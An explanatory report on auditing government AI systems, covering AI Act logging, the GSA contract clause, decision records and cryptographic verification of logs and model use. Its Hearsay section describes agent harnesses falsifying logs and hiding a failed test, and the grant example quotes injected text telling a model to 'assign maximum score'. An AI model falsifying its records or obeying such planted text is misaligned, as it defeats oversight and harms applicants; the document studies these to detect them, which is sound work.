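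CDT's objection applies to government systems. A supplier could fill in NIST's model template perfectly for the benefits office and still leave out the 0.83 threshold, the screen on which investigators see the score, and the rule that delays payment while a case is open. An auditor needs all three to find out why honest claimants wait for their money.

### Renting a general-purpose model

The file is harder to assemble when the agency rents a general-purpose language model. The benefits office might send claim files to a model on a supplier's servers and get back summaries or draft letters. The supplier holds the training data and the weights (the model's fitted numbers), and may provide the same model to thousands of other customers.

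Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties. An agency that uses an office chatbot to assess benefit claims could therefore have to write the Annex IV technical documentation for a model it did not build. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give those who build on them some documentation, including the type and origin of the training data, but the agency would still be describing data it cannot inspect.

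The supplier may also replace the model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a recent case. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic recommended a successor to one of its Claude Sonnet models and told developers that it would retire the older model 61 days later, on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools to shut down the same day, so customers who tested models with those tools had to replace the tools too.

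A test result applies only to the model version that was tested. Suppose the office has tested its letter-drafting model on 500 old claims and found 10 letters with a serious error. If the supplier then switches models, the 2% error rate on file describes a product the office no longer uses. The office can run the same 500 claims through the new model, and may find 20 bad letters. Whether this is evidence that the new model is worse depends on which letters are bad. If the new model repeats the 10 old errors and adds 10 new ones, all 10 changes are for the worse. A split that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in 500 times if the models were equally good. If the new model fixes all 10 old errors and makes 20 new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The office therefore has to keep the result for every test case, because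 it can't distinguish these situations from the overall error rate alone.

### The American clause from March to October 2026

An agency can make this comparison only if it has both models at once, which depends on the contract. In the United States, OMB told agencies in its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), to include certain terms when they buy AI, including one that bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, drafted a standard clause in response, GSAR 552.239-7001, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

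GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It banned foreign AI components, even open-source ones, and made contractors responsible for every AI service provider in their supply chains, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell to the federal government, asked GSA to exempt AI that is embedded in commercial tools or that helps staff without determining what they deliver.

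In June GSA published a second draft, which covered only large language models that process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under American control. It also dropped a licence to use the supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir still asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed several changes but said the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on the data rather than on who developed the model.

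GSA accepted much of this in the final text, which it issued at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

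GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which came from an executive order against "woke AI". A supplier must now make reasonable efforts to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collected reactions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, was relieved and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called the new text a significant improvement but thought an administration could still read it broadly to pressure a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the government keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase nobody has defined. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of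 the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

### What an agency gets from the final text

According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. If the benefits office were a federal agency buying through GSA, the clause would cover its letter-drafting model. It would not cover the model that scores claims, because that is not a language model, even though OMB lists detecting benefit fraud as a presumed high-impact use.

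The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the same system its staff use, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. Zava points out that testing a separate demonstration version would not show how the purchased service behaves. The agency may also suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the supplier fixed the performance problem.

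The supplier must notify the agency within seven days of identifying a material change to the model that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, worsens performance or weakens safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and what harm it found. This rule is weaker than it first appears because the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the office may already have sent out letters from the altered model before it is notified. A supplier that doesn't check for a decline in quality may also never identify one, and so never report it. The June draft had also required 30 days' notice before a supplier added or replaced a language model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this duty in describing the final text.

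Before replacing a model, the supplier must use reasonable efforts to let the agency run the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. In March this was a firm duty, according to the consultancy Winvale. If the supplier itself rents the model from another company, which is common, it only has to pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. The agency may then never have both models running at the same time. It can prepare by storing its test cases with the old model's outputs, so that it can compare the two models with access only to the new one.

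The supplier must provide documentation on the successor model and, for agents, a summary of the recorded steps. It must also explain how to configure the system where compliance depends on the settings. These duties require much less than Annex IV. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters because agency staff can otherwise accept a supplier's standard terms with a click. The supplier must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

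At the end of the contract, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and anything custom-made from them, including fine-tuned weights (those the supplier adjusted for this customer), and document the deletion. This protects claimants but can destroy evidence. If the office's letter-drafting model was fine-tuned on the office's cases and the contract ends in 2028, an auditor examining a 2027 letter in 2029 won't be able to rerun the model. The AI Act's ten-year rule wouldn't prevent this in Europe, because it covers documents, not weights. The American clause allows the government to direct otherwise in writing. An agency that expects appeals or audits should use this option before the contract ends and specify who will keep the weights and for how long.

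## Logging individual decisions

Technical documentation describes a model in general, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to one claimant needs a decision record, a stored entry that lets someone reconstruct a single decision later. The office has to write the record when it makes the decision, because source data, models, screens and letter templates all change, sometimes within days.

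### The record for one flagged claim

On 4 March 2025 a woman who has had three short jobs in the past year applies to the invented benefits office. The model scores her claim at 0.871, above the threshold of 0.83. An investigator holds the payment and asks for payslips, which prove the claim correct, and she gets her money about five weeks late. A full record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
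|---|---|
| Input as it stood | All 22 values the model received, including "jobs declared: 3" and "jobs in wage register: 2" |
| Data sources and times | Claim form, submitted 4 March, 09:10; wage register, read 4 March, 09:12, last updated 1 March |
| Model and threshold | Version 3; threshold 0.83, in force since January 2025 |
| Score | 0.871, flagged |
| What the official saw | Screen layout 5, with the words "high risk" and "jobs do not match", but no score |
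| What the official did and why | Opened the file 6 March, 10:02; held the payment 10:09; reason: "third employer not in register" |
| Notice | Letter of 7 March exactly as sent, asking for payslips, with no mention of a score |
| Later events | Payslips arrived 28 March; case closed 8 April, claim correct |

The third employer had reported its wages late, on 9 March. The wage register now lists three jobs, and with that input the model would score the claim at only 0.64. A reviewer who had only today's register could not explain the flag and might blame the model or the investigator. The stored input lets the reviewer see that the register was out of date and ask how many other claimants had to send in payslips because an employer reported late.

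*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) separates the data needed to replay a decision from the data needed to evaluate it. Solozobov argues that many logs hold enough to feed the same input to the same model and get the same output, but not enough to judge whether the right data were available, whether the model suited the task, or whether the conditions for overriding it were met. In the table, the model version and the 22 values are enough for a replay, but an evaluation also needs the date of the register's last update, the screen and the investigator's reason. The reason shows only what the investigator wrote down, so an auditor needs other evidence to establish whether the investigator made an independent judgement.

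The office also needs records of the 98,000 claims it doesn't flag. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just under a review threshold of 0.75. The payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. A reviewer investigating what went wrong needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for setting it there, but an organisation that logs only alerts would have none of these for that payment. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail: a lightweight record with only the required fields, a sampled one with a short account of the logic and context, and a full one. An organisation that handles millions of payments a day may need the lighter levels. The benefits office can probably keep a full record of every score, and it should, because nobody can add missing inputs afterwards.

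### Language models and agents

If the office also uses a rented language model to summarise claim files, it needs to record the full prompt, meaning all the text sent to the model, including standing instructions that neither the claimant nor the investigator sees. It also needs to record the documents that a search tool found and added to the prompt, the model version, the complete output and the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. If a filter or an official changed the output before anyone acted on it, the office should store both versions.

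These details let a reviewer distinguish between faults that look the same in the output. If a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, the search tool may have failed to retrieve the letter, or the model may have received it and omitted it. A reviewer can tell which happened only by checking whether the stored prompt contains the letter. The office would repair the search in the first case, but would have to change or replace the model in the second.

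When the system is an agent, the office must log its actions as well as its text. For each tool call (a request that the agent sends to another program), the record should hold the arguments, the reply and the account whose permissions the agent used. Suppose an agent looks up a claimant in the wage register with two digits of her birth date swapped, receives a stranger's record and proposes to hold the payment. Its report to the investigator reads "third employer not in register", exactly as in the earlier case. The wrong date appears only in the call's arguments. The American contract clause obliges suppliers to provide a summary of steps, which could easily omit the date.

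Each approval needs its own entry, with the official's name, the time, and the action as the official saw it on the screen. An official who clicked "approve" under "request payslips" may not have agreed to a payment hold that the agent carried out in the same step.

Solozobov thinks the usual scheme fails for agents. His record format has six parts, covering the context, the logic, the links to other systems, the quality of the decision, any human override, and timing. By his count, a rule-based program can fill five of them by construction, but an agent can fill none that way. In his account, an agent spreads a decision over many small steps, the evidence ends up with several companies, and nobody can say who was responsible for which step. He did not examine agents in use, and his view is probably too pessimistic for an office that runs a single agent on its own systems, because that office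 can route every tool call through one program that logs it under the claim number. The problem is much harder if the agent delegates work to another company's agent, because the office may receive only the final answer.

### Why a replay may give a different output

For the scoring model, the office can store only the input and rerun the model if someone complains, as long as it keeps the exact model file, the code that prepares the data and the 22 stored values. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends practices that help with this: a log of each use of the model, version numbers for datasets, and an identifier for each training run, so that engineers can reconstruct how a given model was made.

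Failure can occur because the source data has changed, as in the wage register, or because the supplier has retired the model.

The remaining cause is rounding. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring next word, yet the same prompt often produces different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds to 100, then adds another 0.4 and still has 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition inside the model. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the software picks when two have nearly equal scores, and every later word depends on that choice.

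Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent a large open-weight Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

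Variation can also affect whether an answer is right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) changed only the type and number of chips and the batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. They greatly reduced the variation by storing the model's numbers in the usual 16-bit format but calculating in 32-bit, which makes rounding errors much smaller. Fixing the order of addition instead removes the part of the variation that comes from batching.

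An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can make its summaries repeatable if it accepts slower output, while an office that rents its model depends on the supplier to offer repeatability. Both should store the original output, because that is what the investigator read.

A replay that doesn't match the record is still useful. If an auditor reruns the summary 200 times and 10 of the summaries omit the doctor's letter, this model leaves it out about one time in twenty, and the omission has probably harmed other claimants. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone altered the record, and even when the replay matches, proving that the office used this model on the day takes separate evidence.

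### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the supplier monitor it after sale, and helping the agency monitor its operation. These purposes don't include reconstructing a decision for the person affected. Article 12 also doesn't list required fields for most systems, so a supplier could argue that a log of versions, errors and daily volumes is enough for the benefits model.

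The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end, with date and time, of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An auditor can use these fields to examine a wrongful match, but the minimum doesn't include the similarity score or the threshold. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so the auditor can't use it to estimate how many wanted people the system missed. It makes sense not to require every input to be kept, because a single camera recording at 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, nearly all of it showing people nobody is looking for.

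Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search recorded footage for a face must document each search in the police file and show that record on request to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, leaving out sensitive operational data. If police start a search and are then refused the authorisation it needs, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. A later auditor may therefore be able to confirm that a search took place without learning whom police were looking for.

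Agencies must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the same minimum for suppliers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the supplier of the benefits office's summarising tool rents the language model from another company, and only that company stores the prompts, neither duty seems to cover them. The duties may also not cover the reason an investigator types, because the AI system did not generate it.

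### An appeal after eleven months

Suppose the woman with three jobs had to borrow money during the delay and appeals on 4 February 2026, eleven months after her claim. If the six-month minimum already applied and the office kept logs no longer than that, it would have deleted the input and the score in September 2025. The wage register now lists all three jobs, so without the logs the office can't show why it doubted her, and she can't show that the flag resulted from out-of-date data.

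Annual audits would have the same problem. An auditor who starts examining the 2025 decisions on 1 March 2026 would find no logs from before September 2025. If the office flags claims evenly over the year, the auditor would be unable to reconstruct about 1,330 of the 2,000 flagged claims.

Six months is only a minimum, so the office could not necessarily defend this by citing it. If national law allows appeals for a year, a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should be longer than a year. But the Act doesn't mention appeals here, and other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence and may require earlier deletion. The safest rule for the office is to count the retention period from the end of the last possible appeal, and to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint or an audit begins. Under the European Union's amendments of July 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement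 body, may similarly order organisations to retain data and documents, but only for the systems it supervises directly.

Even the minimum may not apply to this office's 2025 model until August 2030. Until then, retention depends on national law, the contract and the office's own policy.

### The two logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers AI systems in general. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and is written for suppliers who must comply with the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European standard connects the technical specification in the international standard to the law. A supplier that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is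 presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith described ISO/IEC 24970 as having reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 as out for comment among national standards bodies. The planned European publication dates are 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, which would leave suppliers about six months before the high-risk duties begin. To save time, European AI standards may skip the formal vote if the comment round ends in approval, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from that round then go into the standard's next version, so if prEN 18229-1 takes this route, its first edition could contain a flaw that someone has already pointed out.

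In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data themselves and a severity level. The supplier chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in its documentation. It must also justify the accuracy of its timestamps. An auditor needs accurate timestamps to check a claim that an official reviewed every case before the office stopped a payment. If the clocks in the case system and the payment system differ by ten minutes, the auditor can't tell whether a review logged at 10:02 came before a stop logged at 10:09. The supplier must also specify what happens when log storage is full. The benefits model should then stop flagging people, because any further flags would not be recorded.

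According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft mostly requires information about errors: codes, retries, fallback steps and the context of a failure. That suits engineers, but in the case of the late employer no software failed, so a log built around errors could be almost empty.

The European draft has similar limits. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the supplier to verify that it was the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing why the system flagged a particular claimant. Two provisions would help claimants more. The draft counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so a supplier could log the fact that a review never took place. Where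 a hazard can cause irreversible harm, suppliers must provide for keeping logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. For a benefits office, the dispute will be over which harms count as irreversible, since paying arrears doesn't undo an eviction.

### Storage, privacy and the staff

The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. For the benefits office, storage is a minor expense. At 50 kilobytes per claim, a year of full scoring records takes up 5 gigabytes. If the office adds a language model and stores 10 megabytes of scanned documents with each claim, the yearly total rises to one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping the records secure and searchable for years costs more than the disk.

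Privacy is a more serious objection. A decision record contains another copy of the claimant's income, address and family circumstances, and a stored prompt may include whatever she wrote about her health or her former husband. Keeping all of this for ten years in case someone appeals creates a new target for theft and a temptation to use the data for other purposes.

Storing fewer fields is part of the answer. The record needs the 22 values that the model received and the documents that the official saw, but not the rest of the file. Some designs store only a fingerprint of the input, a short code computed from the data. This saves space and exposes less, but it only lets a reviewer check whether a given set of values is the original one. If the register has changed and nobody kept the old values, the reviewer can't recover them from the fingerprint. Fingerprints also protect short fields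 poorly unless the office mixes a secret key into the calculation. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so a computer can compute the fingerprint of each and find the match in well under a second.

The office can also encrypt names, case contents and staff identities with separate keys. An auditor measuring error rates can then see scores and outcomes without names, while an appeal body can open one complete case. This separation works only if different people hold the keys. Destroying a key makes every copy of the data it protects unreadable, including forgotten backups. An office that loses a key loses the evidence, so an outside body should perhaps hold a spare.

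Retention can vary with what is at stake. One possible schedule, with periods chosen for illustration, is this:

| Data | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Full record of a flagged or refused claim | Until the last appeal route has closed, plus one year |
| Full record of other claims | 18 months |
| Score, version, outcome and group data, without names | Five years |
| Model file and data-preparation code | As long as any full record that depends on them |

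Under this schedule, the appeal after eleven months would be decided on the evidence. The reduced records would let an auditor compare error rates over several years, although people with unusual combinations of facts might still be identifiable. VDE's summary similarly recommends that organisations store long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes, and give outsiders access only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

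Managers could also use the same record to monitor staff. It shows that an investigator opened the woman's file at 10:02 and held her payment seven minutes later, and a manager could rank investigators by speed from 2,000 such entries. Investigators who expect this may leave files open longer or choose the standard reason that attracts the fewest questions, which would make the records less reliable as evidence. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system at work, but investigators who only use a fraud model probably don't count as subject to it.

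The log should record which official held a payment and on what grounds, because the claimant may need to know. Rather than log less to protect officials, the office should replace their names with staff numbers, give someone outside the investigators' line of management the key that links the two, and forbid using the log for performance reviews. It should also record who reads the log, so that staff can check whether their managers follow that rule.

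## Proving that logs are complete and the stated model was used

When the woman with three short jobs appeals, her decision record helps her only if nobody has changed it since March 2025. The office that held her payment also keeps the log, and its database administrators can edit any line. An auditor therefore has to check whether the entries are original, whether any are missing, and whether the model named in the log produced the scores.

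### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common standard, the fingerprint has 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain is a log in which each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

As a toy example, suppose H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new record written as a number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts at 0. Months later, an official changes the time of the payment hold from 10:09 to 11:09, so that the investigator seems to have spent an hour on the file rather than seven minutes.

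| Record | As a number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.871 | 871 | 871 | 871 |
| Payment held at 10:09 | 1009, edited to 1109 | 94 | 194 |
| Letter sent on 7 March | 703 | 626 | 735 |
| Case closed on 8 April | 804 | 270 | 658 |

The edit changes every later fingerprint, but the official can simply recalculate them and store the new chain. An auditor who has only the office's copy will find it consistent. The audit needs a checkpoint, a fingerprint that an outsider stores. If the audit office received the number 270 on the evening of 8 April, the altered chain cannot match it. (With the toy function, a forger could easily find a different edit that leads back to 270. With SHA-256 this is out of reach.)

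Someone can still edit entries made since the last checkpoint. If the office sends a checkpoint every night, an official can change the hold time the same afternoon without leaving a trace. A checkpoint is 32 bytes, so the office could easily send one every few minutes.

### Merkle trees

An auditor can check a single record against the end of a chain only by recomputing every later step, which requires all the later records. The woman's representative should not have to read thousands of other people's claims to verify hers.

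A Merkle tree avoids this. The office's software computes a fingerprint for each of the 100,000 claim records of 2025, joins neighbouring fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. This leaves 50,000 fingerprints, then 25,000, then 12,500. After 17 rounds only one remains, called the root, and the office gives it to the audit office. (Seventeen rounds are enough for up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 records.)

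For the appeal, the office hands over the woman's record and 17 other fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. Her representative hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 17, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the last result equals the root that the audit office holds, the record is the one the office put in the tree. The 17 fingerprints take up 544 bytes and reveal nothing about other claimants, as long as each record contains a random value that prevents anyone from guessing its contents. Doubling the number of claims would add one step.

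### Events that nobody wrote down

Both methods protect an entry only once it is in the log. In the earlier example, an office reviewed 140 stopped payments and may have stopped one more without reviewing or logging it. Whether or not it did, the office chains the same 140 entries, so the final fingerprint, the Merkle root and the audit office's checkpoint are identical, and all of them verify. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an omitted entry never gets a number.

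Zhao and colleagues call a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it never gives the verdict "supported" to a false claim or "contradicted" to a true one. They prove that no sound rule can give the verdict "supported" if the audited party could have added a violation without changing any independent record, a situation they call "same records, different worlds". Signatures and outside checkpoints make no difference, because the audited party chooses which entries to sign and submit.

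The remedy is a second writer, a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Zhao and colleagues want official guidance to ask for a named second writer for every class of consequential action. The benefits office could use these:

| Event | Office's own record | Possible second writer |
|---|---|---|
| The office stops a payment | Case log | The bank |
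| The office sends a letter | Letter archive | The mailing contractor |
| Software reads the wage register | Stored input | The register's access log |
| Software sends a prompt to the language model | Stored prompt and output | The model's supplier |
| An investigator weighs the evidence | Typed reason | None |

The auditor checks each record against the other. If a stopped payment appears only in the bank's list, the office's log is incomplete. If it appears only in the office's log, either the entry was invented or the instruction never reached the bank. The second record also has to identify who acted. In Zhao and colleagues' constructed case, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The gateway records only a shared account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth.

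An office should check that its second records exist before it relies on them. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models, does not log calls by default, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. To protect claimants' privacy, a second record should hold only the fields the comparison needs.

### The Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of log on AI agents that write software. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider falsify the log as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, while a log kept outside the harness exposed the falsification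 every time.

The chain was certain to miss the false entries, because each was already false when the harness sealed it. The outside log's performance was harder to predict. The researchers placed it at two points that a harness can't avoid. A relay records every message to and from the model, and another process records every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A public service timestamps the latest row. Scripts then compare this log with the harness's, entry by entry, and report anything missing from either one.

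In those 28 runs the researchers knew what was false. For a harder test, they fixed all the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs, then copied 66 of the logs and altered one entry in each copy. The scripts found 64 of the 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten entries in the 84 clean logs. In an earlier test on unfamiliar log formats, the scripts found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers added exceptions for harmless differences. An agency that compares its own logs this way should expect similar false alarms at first.

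The comparison also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects some of the model's replies, for example when one contains several tool calls, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick out altered logs, the best model identified about half, and panels of three people identified 37%.

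In one experiment, the researchers set up a harness to change a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the record of the model's messages contained the same false result as the harness's log. The record of programs run still held the failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if someone fed the benefits office's agent a false wage record, the agent's messages and the office's log would agree, and the auditor would need the wage register's own access log to find the fraud.

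The experiment covered five harnesses and programming tasks of at most seven minutes, conditions very different from processing a year of benefit claims. The results also depend on whoever runs the outside log being honest. If an agency ran both logs, the second would not be an independent check. The agency could have another body run one of them, or compare its logs with copies held by the model's supplier. In the experiment, the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

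### Committing to a model in advance

Even a complete log that lists "version 3" beside every score doesn't prove that version 3 produced those scores. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes using cryptography to prove this. An agency could commit to its rule before making any decisions and later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. The paper argues that publishing a program's source code can be harmful and is often insufficient, because the public can't tell whether the agency ran that code.

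To commit to a model, the benefits office publishes a fingerprint in January 2025, computed from the model file, the threshold and a long random number. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but the office can't swap the model afterwards without being found out. In 2026 an auditor receives the file, the threshold and the random number, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the published one.

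For a small scoring model this is nearly enough, because the auditor can run all 100,000 stored inputs through the committed file on an ordinary computer and compare the scores with the log. The auditor needs other methods when they aren't allowed to see the model, or when a rerun won't reproduce the output, as with many rented language models.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. The chip measures what it loaded into that area and signs the measurement with a key from the manufacturer. This is called remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed an audit system around it for a science funding agency that uses a language model to help score proposals. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring guide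 secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved version. The design works as follows:

1. The agency publishes a signed list of fingerprints for the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and software.
2. When a proposal arrives, software records the fingerprint of the original file. It then extracts the visible text, takes a second fingerprint, and reports anything suspicious, such as hidden white text telling the model to "assign maximum score".
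3. The chip loads the model and scoring guide into the sealed area and signs its measurement of them.
4. The model scores the proposal there. Before the result leaves the sealed area, software signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the measurement, the time and the output.
5. The bundle goes into a public-style log built on a Merkle tree, and a human panel decides on the grant.

Without seeing the model, an auditor can check that the measurement matches the published list, that the file is the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the output afterwards.

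The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the service that verifies its signatures. Physical access is another weakness. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the secure mode of its H100 chip protects against, and the party being audited may own the building where the chip is kept. Bicakci warns of a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved fingerprints, and prefers an independent custodian.

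The design also doesn't prove that the log is complete. A valid bundle proves only that one evaluation took place as described. If the agency scored a proposal three times and logged only the lowest result, that bundle would pass every check. To reveal such omissions, the sealed software would need to number its evaluations of each proposal, using a counter the agency can't reset, or send each bundle directly to someone outside the agency.

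### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The supplier runs the model it committed to and produces a file that anyone can use to check that the output came from that model, without seeing the model's weights or repeating the computation.

Such checks are possible because verifying a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier states that A × B = C, where each table has 5,000 rows and columns. Computing C takes 125 billion multiplications. An auditor can pick a random column r of 5,000 numbers and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes 75 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, as in some proof systems, a wrong C passes this test less than once in a billion tries. A proof system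 links many tests of this kind through all the layers of the model. It derives the random numbers from a hash of values the supplier has already committed to, so the supplier can't choose numbers that would let a wrong answer pass. It also masks the data so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

In April 2026 Bicakci considered these proofs far too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters, based on fitted numbers. By November two systems had handled models of that size or larger. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, intended partly to detect a middleman who secretly substitutes another model to save money. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a competing system and compared it with FlashProve. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the output of models exactly as suppliers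 normally run them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses an older system, zkLLM, as its point of comparison.

| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of graphics-chip time | By design; part of the argument is unfinished |
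| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion active per token) | About 111 tokens a second on one chip, in batches | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | No |

The rows are not directly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, while a Sable proof covers an entire reply. Hardware also affects proving time. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small and old model, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable, and 70 to 95 times as long with FlashProve, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

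A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If the benefits office summarised each of its 100,000 claim files with such a model, proving every summary would cost $6,400, occupy one chip for 107 days and fill about 14 terabytes. An auditor needs only a sample. The office could commit to its prompts and summaries with a Merkle root, and the auditor could then request proofs for 300 summaries picked at random. This would cost about $19 and take less than eight hours. If all 300 proofs verify, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the summaries came from a different model or were altered.

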